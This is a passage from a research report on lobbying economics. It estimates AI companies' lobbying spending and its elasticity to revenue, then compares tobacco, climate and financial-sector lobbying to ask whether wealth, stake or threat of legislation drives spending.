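The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) gives the second-quarter figures, and Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) gives the first-quarter figures for OpenAI and Anthropic. A year earlier, in the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $360,000 and OpenAI $560,000. Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* gives OpenAI's 2025 total. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives Nvidia's 2025 total, which it describes as seven times the 2024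 level. The first-quarter estimate for Nvidia assumes its average quarterly spending in 2025, since Axios reports that Nvidia's spending held steady.

The estimate for Anthropic in 2024 rests on the Examiner's report that the company spent $180,000 in the first quarter and more in each quarter after that. If quarterly spending had reached no more than $360,000 by the end of the year, the annual total was between $0.7 million and $1.3 million. The Examiner puts Anthropic's spending from 2023 to 2025 at just over $5.1 million, at least $0.5 million more than these figures allow. It also reports payments of about $1.2 million to three outside firms, so it may have counted some of those payments twice.

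The same problem probably affects the most recent figure. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published in October 2026 by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that the three companies spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, up 23% from the second quarter and 61% from a year earlier. That implies they spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the companies' own totals for that quarter add up to $4.4 million.

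Fees to outside firms could explain most of the gap. Oprysko reports that Anthropic paid outside firms $490,000 in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI paid them $330,000. Bloomberg Government's comparison of Nvidia with the record labels' trade group suggests that Nvidia paid them about $1 million in 2025, an average of $250,000 a quarter. The three companies' fees total about $1.1 million a quarter, roughly two-thirds of the gap. Fees may well have risen in the second quarter, when the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic and the company's models went offline.

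POGO's total for the longer period is also higher than the companies' combined total. POGO reports about $37 million since the start of 2024, which leaves $29.5 million for the period before the third quarter of 2026. The company totals for that period add up to about $23 million.

If double counting inflated the third-quarter total by the same proportion as the second-quarter total, the three companies actually spent about $5.4 million, still about twice their quarterly average for 2025. The growth rates of 23% and 61% are more reliable than the dollar figure because they hold as long as outside firms' share of the spending has not changed much.

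### An elasticity for Anthropic

Anthropic's lobbying spending rose almost 15-fold, from $210,000 in 2023 to $3.1 million in 2025. Its 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, according to Dina (2026), *'We must pay Google the difference'*. The best available substitute for its 2023 revenue is the annual run rate (usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) of $87 million in January 2024, given in Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. On these figures, revenue grew about 53-fold.

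The elasticity is the logarithm of lobbying growth (14.8-fold) divided by the logarithm of revenue growth (53-fold), or 2.69/3.97, which is 0.68. At that rate, each doubling of Anthropic's revenue came with about 60% more lobbying. Dividing the percentage increases, about 1,400% for lobbying and 5,200% for revenue, would give 0.27, but this is misleading for changes this large because the result would be different if the same growth were split into yearly steps.

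Anthropic was growing fast in 2023, so its revenue for that year was probably below $87 million. If it was $40 million, the elasticity falls to 0.57. The elasticity is also sensitive to the lobbying figure, because that figure is so small. If Anthropic had spent $300,000 on lobbying in 2023 instead of $210,000, the elasticity would be 0.59.

Results for more recent periods are lower and less stable. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue for the first halves of 2025 and 2026, and Fortune (2026) gives quarterly figures.

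| Period | Growth in revenue | Growth in lobbying | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | 53-fold | 15-fold | 0.68 |
| First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 13.5-fold | Just under threefold | 0.4 |
| Q1 2025 to Q1 2026 | 11-fold | 4.3-fold | 0.6 |
| Q2 2025 to Q2 2026 | 15-fold | Slightly over twofold | 0.3 |

One quarter's elasticity is twice its neighbor's, but the two should be similar if revenue determined lobbying. The high early figure also partly reflects a new company's one-time step of setting up its first Washington office. For the next few years, an elasticity of 0.3 to 0.6 seems a more sensible guess than 0.68, though it rests on a single company. In that range, a doubling of revenue would go with 23% to 52% more lobbying.

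Reverse causation is unlikely to have affected these results much. If lobbying increased revenue at the rate Huneeus and Kim estimate, a 15-fold rise in lobbying spending would have slightly more than doubled Anthropic's revenue. The remaining 24-fold growth would need another explanation, and sales of its Claude models are an obvious one.

Nvidia's lobbying is harder to fit to a stable elasticity. Its revenue more than doubled in the financial year that ended in January 2025, yet it spent only about $0.7 million on lobbying in 2024. The next year its revenue grew by roughly two-thirds and its lobbying spending grew sevenfold, an elasticity of nearly 4. The difference in 2025 was the fight over whether Nvidia could sell advanced chips to China. Anthropic, a much smaller company, spent more on lobbying than Nvidia in the second quarter of 2026.

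### Whether money ever limited spending

Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown in dollars but shrunk as a share of its revenue. The company spent at least $2.40 on lobbying for every $1,000 of revenue in 2023, about 67 cents in 2025 and 22 cents in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September. Even if Anthropic had spent all of the $7.5 million that POGO attributes to the three companies, that would be only 44 cents per $1,000 of revenue.

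Revenue is a poor measure of what a young company can afford, because investors cover its losses. Dina reports that Anthropic's operating loss in 2024 was $2.98 billion, more than 2,000 times what it spent on lobbying that year. The company ended 2025 with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments. By September 2026 it had $146.6 billion available, including a credit line, or about 74,000 times its second-quarter lobbying spending.

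A shortage of cash has almost certainly not held back Anthropic's lobbying since 2024, so the contest model gives no reason to expect more wealth alone to increase it. Other limits may have mattered, since experienced lobbyists are scarce, managers have little time, and a new office needs months to become useful. Oprysko reports that Anthropic hired three outside firms at the end of 2025 and three more in the first half of 2026, a pace that looks more like a company building up an operation than one responding to sudden wealth.

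Google and Microsoft spent about as much on lobbying in the first half of 2026 as in previous years, despite the AI boom, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a summary of *Financial Times* reporting. Even so, managers at a rich company may approve a lobbying budget without asking what it will achieve.

### Why the series cannot settle the question

Anthropic's wealth, its stake in policy and the threats it faced all grew between 2023 and 2026. Axios links its record spending in the first quarter of 2026 to a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and the company's report for that quarter lists defense procurement and "acceptable use policy" among its subjects. The export controls followed in the next quarter. Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 AI bills by October 2026, according to POGO. A few years of data from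 one company cannot show how much it would have spent if its revenue had grown without new threats from Washington.

The timing weakly suggests that political disputes affect lobbying spending more than revenue does. Nvidia's spending jumped when chip exports were in question, not when its sales first took off. Anthropic's grew fastest as it entered its dispute with the Pentagon. But both companies were also growing very quickly, and almost any quarter has some political dispute that could seem to explain a rise in spending.

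Even a perfectly measured elasticity would describe total spending, some of which supports the advocate's side. The Examiner reports that in 2025 OpenAI and Google supported a federal provision that would in effect have barred states from regulating AI, while Anthropic lobbied against it. The Senate removed the provision. For an advocate defending state laws, Anthropic's growing budget probably made influence cheaper. A useful measure of *b* would have to separate each company's spending by bill and position, but companies do not have to state their positions in the federal reports.

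## Separating wealth from threat with tobacco and fossil fuels

AI companies grew rich and drew the attention of Congress in the same few years, so we can't tell from their records which of the two makes them spend on lobbying. Cigarette makers and oil companies had been rich for decades before Congress came close to passing laws that would cost them a lot. If wealth drives lobbying, their spending should have stayed high whatever Congress was doing, but if the threat of legislation drives it, their spending should have jumped when a costly bill gained support and dropped once the bill failed or passed.

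### Tobacco before the lobbying reports

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. A few months later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates advertising, adopted a rule that would have required health warnings on cigarette packs and in cigarette advertisements. The tobacco companies took the matter to Congress, where they had more support.

The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965 required every pack to carry a mild warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". In exchange, the law barred the FTC from requiring warnings in advertisements until 1969 and barred states and cities from requiring warnings of their own. The label later helped the companies in court, where they argued that smokers who sued them had read it and knew the risk.

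Nobody knows how much the companies spent on this law, because Congress did not require anything like today's lobbying reports until 1995. The usable record therefore starts in 1996, by which time the industry had been rich for most of the century.

### The surge of 1998

In August 1996 President Clinton declared nicotine an addictive drug and ordered the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate cigarettes. The following month, the Los Angeles Times published *Tobacco's '96 Lobbying Tab Is $15 Million*. Given the date, that figure probably covers only January to June.

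State attorneys general were also suing the companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. In June 1997 the companies offered to pay $368 billion over 25 years to settle. In a speech in the Congressional Record (1998), a Nebraska senator attributed the offer to fear of what juries would do with evidence that the companies had known nicotine was addictive and lied about it. The deal needed an act of Congress. Public Citizen's *Big Tobacco’s Lobbying Expenses Hit $35.5 Million* (1998) links the rise in lobbying in 1997 to the industry's campaign for that act, so much of that year's lobbying money went to supporting a law.

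In April 1998, Senator John McCain introduced a bill that removed most of the protection from lawsuits. According to PBS's *Senator John McCain (R-AZ)*, the tobacco companies said the bill would bankrupt most of them and walked away. Public Citizen's *Big Tobacco Lobbying Costs $81,000 Per Member of Congress* (1998) found that the companies spent more than $43 million on lobbying in the first half of 1998, 174% more than in the same months of 1997, and at least another $40 million on advertising. A 1998 complaint to the Federal Election Commission records that the Senate voted 57 to 42 in the bill's favor in a procedural vote that June. Its supporters needed 60 votes, so the bill died.

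| Half-year | Federal tobacco lobbying | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 1996 | $15 million | The FDA prepares to regulate cigarettes |
| January–June 1997 | About $16 million | The companies negotiate a settlement |
| July–December 1997 | About $20 million | They ask Congress to enact it |
| January–June 1998 | $43 million | They fight the McCain bill |
| July–December 1998 | About $24 million | They settle with the states |
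| Average half of 1999 | About $12 million | Congress has no comparable bill |

The 1997 figures are calculated from Public Citizen's totals and growth rate. The late 1998 figure is the full-year total of $67.4 million in California Healthline's *Insurance, Tobacco Lead Spending Barrage* (1999) minus Public Citizen's $43 million. The two amounts come from different counts, so the result could be off by several million dollars. The 1999 figure comes from *Mapping the Lobbying Footprint of Harmful Industries* (Chung, Cullerton and Lacy-Nichols, 2024). *Mapping the Lobbying Footprint* puts tobacco lobbying at over $110 million in 1998 and just over $35 million in 1999, both in 2020 dollars. The 1999 amount is about $24 million in 1999 prices.

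Profits moved in the opposite direction from lobbying spending. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, earned about $6.3 billion in 1997, $5.4 billion in 1998 and $7.7 billion in 1999. These figures include its Kraft food and Miller beer businesses, and the cost of settling lawsuits lowered the 1998 figure. Still, an industry that lobbied in proportion to its profits would have cut its spending in 1998 and raised it in 1999.

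British American Tobacco spent $25.2 million on lobbying in 1998 and Philip Morris spent $23 million, together 72% of the industry's total. The contest model predicts this concentration when a few companies have most of the stake and cannot count on others to pay.

### Tobacco lobbying since the settlement

In November 1998 the four largest tobacco companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, at a cost of $206 billion. They covered the payments largely by raising cigarette prices, and stayed very profitable. Chung and colleagues found that from then to 2020, the industry spent between $20 million and $40 million a year on federal lobbying, in 2020 dollars.

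The latest figures are probably in the same range. The *U.S. Tobacco Lobbyist and Lobbying Firm Registration Tracker*, published by the anti-smoking group ASH, lists $20.37 million spent on lobbying in 2026 as of October 1. Third-quarter reports are not due until later in October, so this sum may cover only six months. At that rate, the full-year total would be about $41 million, or roughly $33 million in 2020 dollars. If the sum covers nine months, the full-year total would be about $22 million in 2020 dollars. The industry has been profitable for the 28 years since 1998, but it now spends well under a third of what it spent that year.

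The threat returned once, in June 2009, when Congress gave the FDA the power to regulate tobacco, which the companies had fought over since 1996. Yet in the 15 months before the vote, tobacco companies paid lobbying firms less than half of what they had spent to defeat the 1998 bill, according to a CQ Politics article reposted by the Magnolia Tribune (2009). The article attributes the drop to mergers and disunity among the companies. Altria, Philip Morris's renamed parent company, supported the law because it hoped the rules would protect its position as market leader.

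So a serious threat to an industry does not always bring a surge in spending. Altria, the richest tobacco company, spent money opposing the bill in 1998 but sided with the advocates in 2009. The merger explanation is less convincing, because lobbying tended to rise after the mergers that Cowgill and colleagues studied. But the CQ figures cover only payments to outside firms, and a merged company needs fewer of those firms.

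Federal lobbying could also look flat because some of it moved to the states. ASH counted 927 registrations of tobacco lobbyists and lobbying firms in state capitals in 2023, 1,275 in 2025 and 1,199 in 2026. Philip Morris International accounts for much of the growth. Its registrations rose from 48 in 2021 to 241 in 2026 as its stake in a new product, nicotine pouches, grew. It is now lobbying on a Delaware bill that would define pouches as tobacco products.

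By contrast, registrations for the e-cigarette maker Juul fell from 138 in 2021 to 26 in 2024. Juul still faced a threat from regulators in those years, but it was short of money. In 2023 it agreed to pay $462 million to settle claims by several states that it had marketed to young people. Juul is the only case in the tobacco record where wealth seems to have mattered, and it fits the model's prediction that money limits spending only for companies that are running out of it.

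### California's tobacco tax votes

Lobbying reports show what companies spend but reveal little about what an advocate pays. Ballot measures have a clear result and records of both sides' spending, and Californians have voted on five proposals to raise cigarette taxes since 1988. The tax increases in the table come from Capital & Main's *Ballot Bullies*, Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 29, Tobacco Tax for Cancer Research Fund Initiative (June 2012)* and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 1999). The UCSF source also gives both sides' spending for 1998, and Capital & Main's *After the Vote* gives it for 2016. The spending figures for 1988, 2006 and 2012 are approximate.

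| Vote | Tax increase per pack | Industry spent | Supporters spent | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1988, Prop 99 | $0.25 | $21 million | $2 million | 58%, passed |
| November 1998, Prop 10 | $0.50 | $29.4 million | $7 million | 50.5%, passed |
| November 2006, Prop 86 | $2.60 | $66 million | $16 million | 48.3%, failed |
| June 2012, Prop 29 | $1.00 | $47 million | $12 million | 49.8%, failed |
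| November 2016, Prop 56 | $2.00 | $71 million | $35 million | 64%, passed |

Supporters won with about $2 million in 1988 and $35 million in 2016, a ninefold increase after inflation. The industry's spending rose by only about two-thirds after inflation.

But the supporters were also asking for larger tax increases. In 1988 they spent about $8 million for each dollar of tax they added to a pack of cigarettes, compared with $14 million in 1998 and about $18 million in 2016. Inflation raises both the campaign's costs and the tax, so it cancels out in this comparison. In real terms, the cost of adding a given amount of tax roughly doubled in 28 years, an average increase of only about 3% a year.

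Even a doubling may be too high, because the 2016 campaign may have spent more than it needed to. Supporters in 1998 spent $7 million and only just won. In 2016 they won by 28 points and could presumably have won with less money, though we don't know how much less.

The industry's larger budgets also bought it less than the contest formula would suggest. If a dollar counted equally on both sides, supporters' shares of the spending would have given them chances of about 9%, 19%, 20%, 20% and 33% in the five votes. They would have expected to win about one, but they won three. Under the formula, the chance of winning at least three was about one in twenty. One reason for their success is that advocates choose what to put on the ballot and when, and they pick taxes that poll well. Nationally, voters sided with tobacco control on 32 of 42 state measures between 1988 and 2006.

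Money probably decided the 2012 vote on Proposition 29. In April of that year, UCSF (2012) reported that over 60% of the public supported the measure and asked whether the tobacco industry's advertisements could reduce that support. Seven weeks later, the measure lost by less than half a percentage point. Support for ballot measures often falls as a vote approaches, but this result was so close that almost anything that moved votes was enough to change it.

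Several other things changed between these votes, including how many Californians smoked. *A Special Role for Lawyers in a Social Norm Change Movement* reports that the share of adults who smoke fell from 22.7% in 1988 to 14.0% in 2006, which left fewer voters who would pay the tax themselves. The first vote caused some of that decline. Proposition 99 set aside 20% of its revenue for programs to reduce smoking, so the advocates' $2 million in 1988 created a state-funded campaign that weakened the industry for decades.

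The 2012 vote took place at a June primary, when turnout is low, and the 2016 vote at a presidential election. The 2016 measure also had different supporters. The League of Women Voters of California's *Proposition 56* (2016) reports that by mid-September 2016 the state's hospital association had given $10 million, a council of service workers' unions $2.1 million, and the dentists' and doctors' associations about $1 million each. Most of the new tax was to pay for health care for low-income Californians, so these groups stood to benefit. They helped supporters raise three times as much as in 2012 and cut the industry's advantage from about 4:1 to 2:1.

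California's result in 2016 was not typical. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Tobacco Company Cash Crushes Tax Increases* (2017) reports that most of that year's tobacco tax measures failed. In North Dakota, opponents led by R.J. Reynolds and Altria raised $3.6 million, a large sum in a state with fewer than 800,000 people. Anti-smoking groups blamed the money. An analyst at Ballotpedia, which tracks ballot measures, thought that publicity about the states' lawsuit had helped tax increases pass in the 1990s and that voters had since become more interested in how the revenue would be spent. Both explanations could be true, and either would make winning more expensive than it was in the 1990s.

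### Climate lobbying from 2000 to 2016

Oil companies and electric utilities give a cleaner test, because one company's profits fell by more than half in the year when the threat was greatest. The longest series of estimates of climate lobbying spending is in *The climate lobby*, by the sociologist Brulle (2018). He searched federal lobbying reports for twelve terms, such as "climate change", "cap and trade", "Keystone" and "fuel economy", and found 64,162 reports that used at least one. For each sector and year, he calculated the share of the sector's reports that used any of the terms and counted the same share of its lobbying spending as climate lobbying.

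By this measure, organizations spent more than $2 billion (in 2016 dollars) on climate lobbying between 2000 and 2016, or 3.9% of all federal lobbying spending. Electric utilities spent $554 million, fossil fuel companies $370 million and the transportation sector $252 million. Together with general business associations, these three sectors outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one.

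The table compares Brulle's totals for each two-year Congress with the net income that ExxonMobil, the largest American oil company, reported for the same years.

| Congress | Climate hearings | Climate bills | Climate lobbying | ExxonMobil's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | 18 | 64 | $58 million | $27 billion |
| 2003–04 | 7 | 80 | $58 million | $47 billion |
| 2005–06 | 20 | 100 | $93 million | $76 billion |
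| 2007–08 | 157 | 124 | $443 million | $86 billion |
| 2009–10 | 107 | 248 | $716 million | $50 billion |
| 2011–12 | 41 | 114 | $315 million | $86 billion |
| 2013–14 | 53 | 234 | $229 million | $65 billion |
| 2015–16 | 51 | 92 | $154 million | $24 billion |

The main event was the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped U.S. greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The House passed it in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, and the Senate gave up on its own version in July 2010. Climate lobbying peaked in 2009 at $362 million, more than 9% of all federal lobbying spending. That year, the recession cut ExxonMobil's profit from $45 billion to $19 billion. By 2011–12, its profit had fully recovered, Republicans controlled the House, and climate lobbying had fallen by more than half.

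Across the eight Congresses, climate lobbying has a correlation of 0.80 with the number of hearings and 0.30 with ExxonMobil's profit. With only eight data points, the weaker correlation could easily be chance. ExxonMobil is also an imperfect stand-in for the group, since utilities spent more on climate lobbying than oil companies did and had much steadier earnings. But this difference helps the argument, because steady earnings cannot explain an eightfold jump in spending between 2005–06 and 2009–10.

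Counting bills is a poor way to measure threat. Members of Congress introduced almost as many climate bills in 2013–14 as in 2009–10, but lobbying spending kept falling. Brulle explains that about half of the later bills were meant to hinder climate action and President Obama would have vetoed them, while the House would not have passed the others. Lobbyists seem to have recognized the bills as symbolic. The same caution applies to POGO's count of AI bills.

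Spending did not simply rise and fall with the threat. It rose almost fivefold in 2007–08, while President Bush could still veto any bill, apparently because companies were preparing for a law they expected under the next president. After the threat passed, spending fell slowly, and in 2015–16 it was still two-thirds higher than in 2005–06. Tobacco lobbying fell back within a year, perhaps because the settlement had ended the industry's largest dispute, whereas the climate bill's failure left climate policy unsettled.

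The totals also mix supporters with opponents. Brulle's search terms include "renewable energy" and "clean energy", and the economic stimulus law of February 2009 contained tens of billions of dollars for both. Some of the companies lobbying during the 2009 peak were asking for money rather than fighting regulation. Brulle calls his reading of the timing "primarily anecdotal".

Within the energy industry, a company's position depended on what it stood to gain or lose. Brulle reviews a study by Kim and colleagues, which found that utilities with a lot of gas-fired capacity lobbied for the legislation and those that burned coal lobbied against it. He also reviews a study by Delmas and colleagues, which found that companies with very high or very low emissions lobbied heavily, while those in the middle spent little. All of these companies faced the same bill in the same years, so the differences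 in their lobbying can be explained by their stakes in the bill but not by the threat it posed.

Some companies paid for both sides of the fight over a climate law. Brulle cites work by Grumbach, who found the same companies in a coalition that supported the law and in another that opposed it. Grumbach thinks they supported it as insurance in case some law became unavoidable, and notes that the companies in the supporting coalition stopped lobbying for a law as soon as that threat was gone. AI companies that endorse regulation could be doing the same, in which case advocates should not count on their help once a bill becomes less likely to pass.

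### How lobbying changed the climate bill's chances

Spending $700 million does not prove that the money had an effect. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode tried to measure the effect in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019). Gabbatiss (2019) describes their study in detail in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*. Meng and Rode had to find out which companies expected to gain from Waxman-Markey and which expected to lose. Company statements are unreliable on this point, so they used prices from two markets.

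The first was a prediction market, where people could buy a contract that paid $1 if a cap-and-trade law passed by a certain date and nothing otherwise. A price of 40 cents meant traders thought the law had about a 40% chance of passing. The second was the stock market. On days when the contract's price moved, the researchers compared the change in each company's share price with the change expected from the market as a whole.

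Suppose the contract rises from 40 to 50 cents and a company's shares fall by an extra 0.5%. A 10-point rise in the bill's chances has cost the company 0.5% of its value, so going from no chance to certain passage would cost it about 5%. If the company is worth $20 billion, its stake in the bill is about $1 billion. A company whose shares rise with the contract expects to gain from the bill.

*Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets* (Meng, 2014) had already used this method to estimate that the bill would reduce the value of listed American companies by $150 billion, or about 1%. Few people traded the contract, so one large bet could have distorted its price. Meng therefore relied on days with both heavy trading and political news from outside the market, such as the day in April 2010 when Senator Lindsey Graham withdrew his support. As a check, he compared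 industries near the bill's cutoff for free permits. Those that used just enough energy to qualify did better than those that just missed it, which suggests that investors knew the bill's terms.

Meng and Rode next compared each company's stake with its spending on the bill and found that companies with more to gain or lose spent more. This is the most direct evidence for the stake route in either industry. Some of the largest spenders, including General Electric and the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, expected to gain. *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, reports that the winners as a group outspent the losers.

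To estimate how spending affected the bill's chances, they fitted a model in which each company lobbies for its own benefit. They concluded that companies that stood to lose from the bill got more for their money than those that stood to gain. They estimated that lobbying reduced the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%, a drop of 13 percentage points. They valued the climate damage that the bill would have prevented at $467 billion, and 13% of that is the $60 billion in Gabbatiss's headline.

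The 13-point figure is a rough estimate because Congress voted on only one bill, so it depends on the model rather than on a comparison of many outcomes. McMahon's *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion* notes that the data cover only listed companies, which did about 86% of the lobbying on the bill, and leave out advocacy groups. Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy* lists other reasons for the bill's failure, including the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which cost Democrats their 60th vote, and President Obama's decision to put health care first.

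The finding that opponents got more for their money is less certain than the overall effect. Meng's 2014 paper, which studied the same bill with similar data, found that lobbying spending was equally effective for winners and losers. Kang's estimate of the same gap for energy policy was also uncertain.

Even so, the estimate is useful for deciding when to spend. The bill still had a 42% chance of passing in 2009 and 2010, when its opponents spent the most. In 2003 hardly anyone lobbied on climate bills, because they were not going to pass. An advocate who took low industry spending as a sign that influence was cheap would have spent heavily that year, when almost no amount of money could have produced a law. When threat drives spending, industries spend the most when advocates have a real chance of winning.

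Meng and Rode also suggest a way to reduce opposition without outspending it. The Waxman-Markey bill would have given away many of its emission permits, and they calculate that giving more of them to the companies that stood to lose most would have cut the lobbying against it. Such a concession reduces what the industry stands to lose, but it costs the public the money the government could have raised by selling the permits.

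### Six climate policies in the European Union

Waxman-Markey was one bill in one country, but *Affluence, congruence, and lobbying success in EU climate policy* (De Bruycker and Colli, 2023) covers six issues on which the European Union (EU) had polled its citizens between 2012 and 2014, including air quality standards, energy efficiency and shale gas. The study identified 157 interest groups from news articles and a survey of lobbyists. It counted a group as successful if the EU's binding decisions by 2017 matched the group's position for or against stricter rules.

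Groups that spent more than €1 million a year on lobbying had an 87% chance of success, compared with 71% for groups that spent up to €100,000. Public opinion made a much larger difference. A group had a 34% chance of success when 40% of citizens supported its position, and an 85% chance when 60% did. Money helped only when between 40% and 72% of citizens agreed with the group. When support was lower, money made no detectable difference, and when it was higher, the group would probably have won anyway.

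Proposition 29 is consistent with this. It began with just over 60% support, inside the range where money helps, and the industry's $47 million was enough to defeat it. If the pattern holds more widely, a richer industry makes advocacy more expensive mainly on questions that divide the public. Whether public and media attention has the same effect is a separate question, since people can agree on an issue they rarely think about.

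The European percentages are weaker evidence than they appear because they rest on six outcomes, however many groups the study includes. The EU adopted rules on five of the six issues, so on those five every supporter of stricter rules counted as a winner and every opponent as a loser. Of the 109 groups with a clear position, 88 were supporters and 87 were successful. The study also counts a law as a defeat for industry even if lobbyists weakened it, and De Bruycker and Colli note that most business opponents in the EU try to weaken laws rather than block them. They measured budgets in 2017, after the EU had decided some of the issues.

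### Scoring wealth, stake and threat

| Explanation | Tobacco | Fossil fuels and utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Weak. Lobbying fell by two-thirds in 1999 while Philip Morris's profits rose. Juul is a possible exception. | Weak. Climate lobbying peaked when ExxonMobil's profits had fallen by more than half. |
| Stake | Moderate. Altria changed sides when it expected to gain, and lobbying followed new products to the states. | Strong. Companies with more to gain or lose from the same bill spent more. |
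| Threat | Strong in 1998, weak in 2009 when the industry was divided. | Strong. Spending rose and fell with the chance of a law. |

Changes in stake and threat are hard to tell apart over time. When McCain removed the protection from lawsuits, he made his bill more expensive for the companies, and the Senate's support made it more likely to pass. The companies' expected loss is the bill's cost to them multiplied by its chance of passing, so the lobbying totals would look the same whichever had risen more. Meng and Rode could measure the stake separately only because a prediction market happened to exist for the bill they studied. A funder could now do the same for AI legislation if a prediction market lists the bill and enough people trade on it.

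An industry may spend more when it is threatened, but its wealth may limit how much more it can spend, which yearly totals cannot show. The tobacco companies found an extra $27 million for lobbying within a year, and $40 million for advertising, without having to raise it from anyone. Environmental groups had strong reasons to fight for Waxman-Markey but accounted for only about 3% of climate lobbying.

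The tobacco and fossil fuel industries were already rich when the reports began. The data therefore show that rich companies do not lobby more just because they become richer, but they don't show what happens while a small industry becomes a large one. The biggest AI companies are probably past that stage, since Anthropic can already afford far more lobbying than it buys.

The weakest part of the evidence is still the link between industry spending and what advocates have to spend. In California, the cost of adding a dollar of tax to a pack of cigarettes roughly doubled between 1988 and 2016. In Congress, advocates failed to get FDA regulation of tobacco in 1998 and succeeded in 2009, when the industry was still very profitable but no longer united.

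## Counting the cost after a law passes, from banks to cryptocurrency

In July 2010, a year after giving the FDA power over tobacco, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the broadest change to American financial regulation since the 1930s. The law created a bureau to protect borrowers, brought most derivatives trading under federal rules and required agencies to write hundreds of new regulations. The banks that had fought it kept lobbying after it passed. Their records help show how much it can cost to defend a policy after its adoption (its upkeep).

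### Bank lobbying before and after the crisis

The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis counted $2.7 billion of federal lobbying by the financial sector from 1999 to 2008, an average of $270 million a year. The table covers the years from the crisis onwards. Its lobbying figures come from Fortune (2017) and two publications by Americans for Financial Reform, *Opposition to Financial Regulatory Reform Activities* (2010) and *Wall Street Money in Washington* (2021). Its output figures, which measure the value that finance and insurance companies add to the economy, come from FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* series.

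| Period | Stage | Lobbying per year | Output per year | Lobbying per $1,000 of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Crisis and bailout | $457 million | $871 billion | 52 cents |
| 2009 | Congress debates reform | $465 million | $967 billion | 48 cents |
| 2015–16 | Agencies write and enforce the rules | $450 million | $1,433 billion | 31 cents |
| 2019–20 | Congress has loosened some rules | $523 million | $1,686 billion | 31 cents |

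The lobbying totals include real estate, which the output figures exclude, and the 2015–16 total probably excludes health insurers, but the trend is still clear enough. Between 2009 and 2019–20, the sector's output grew by 74%, while its lobbying spending grew by 12%, less than inflation. That is an elasticity of about 0.2, lower than the 0.3 to 0.6 estimated for Anthropic.

Campaign contributions followed a different pattern from lobbying, rising from $1.1 billion in the 2015–16 election cycle to nearly $2 billion in 2019–20. Michael Bloomberg and Tom Steyer, both wealthy presidential candidates, account for $228 million of the later figure through their companies. Ansolabehere and colleagues' view that wealth drives giving by individuals fits the contributions better than it fits the lobbying totals.

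Lenders had lobbied on mortgage rules well before the crisis. *A Fistful of Dollars* (Igan, Mishra and Tressel, 2011) compared lenders' lobbying reports with the mortgages they made between 2000 and 2007. Lenders that lobbied more on mortgages made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes, sold a faster-growing share of their loans to investors and expanded their lending faster. In 2008, more borrowers fell behind on their payments in the areas where these lenders had grown most.

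Igan and colleagues tested whether the explanation was just that reckless lenders lobby more about everything. They looked at lobbying on issues unrelated to mortgages and compared how lobbying lenders and other lenders responded to state laws. The main results held up. The lobbying lenders' shares did worse than expected when Lehman Brothers collapsed and better than expected when the government announced its bailout, and these lenders were more likely to receive bailout money.

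Lenders that plan to make risky loans have more to lose from strict rules, so the risk may have led to the lobbying rather than the reverse. Either way, an advocate who wanted tighter mortgage rules in 2005 faced opponents with a lot at stake while few voters were paying attention. Reform was expensive to pursue even though the industry was smaller than it is now.

### How reform passed against a rich industry

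Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition of consumer groups and labor unions, led the outside campaign for Dodd-Frank. Its organizer told Roll Call (2009) that it had $3 million to $5 million to spend, but the Center for Public Integrity (2010) put its budget at $1.4 million. The coalition drew about 60 lobbyists from its member groups, while the industry had more than 3,000, including 85 from the US Chamber of Commerce.

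Nobody knows how much the industry spent on the law. The companies and groups that lobbied on financial reform spent $1.3 billion on lobbying of every kind in 2009 and early 2010. The Center for Public Integrity calculates that if a tenth of this went to financial reform, they spent $133 million on it. Under Tullock's formula, the coalition's $1.4 million budget would give the advocates a 1% chance of winning against that sum. The budget excludes what the coalition's members spent themselves, but even ten times as much money would have raised the chance only to about 10%.

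The formula fails here because it leaves out how the crisis had changed the politics before anyone spent money. Taxpayers had just rescued the banks, unemployment was near 10%, and Democrats held large majorities in both chambers. Experts who spoke to the Center for Public Integrity thought anger over bailouts and bonuses had overwhelmed the lobbying. In the terms of Kang's energy study, the bill started with a high chance of passing, so a small budget could affect its contents.

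The banks still won concessions. The Senate passed the final bill by 60 votes to 39, with no votes to spare, and Democrats had to drop a $19 billion fee on large financial companies to keep the support of Scott Brown, a Massachusetts Republican. The advocates' greatest success was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed in 2007, when it had little chance of becoming law. Developing the idea early cost very little. A large campaign for it in 2007 would probably have failed, and no funder could have known that a crisis was a year away.

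### Lobbying after the vote

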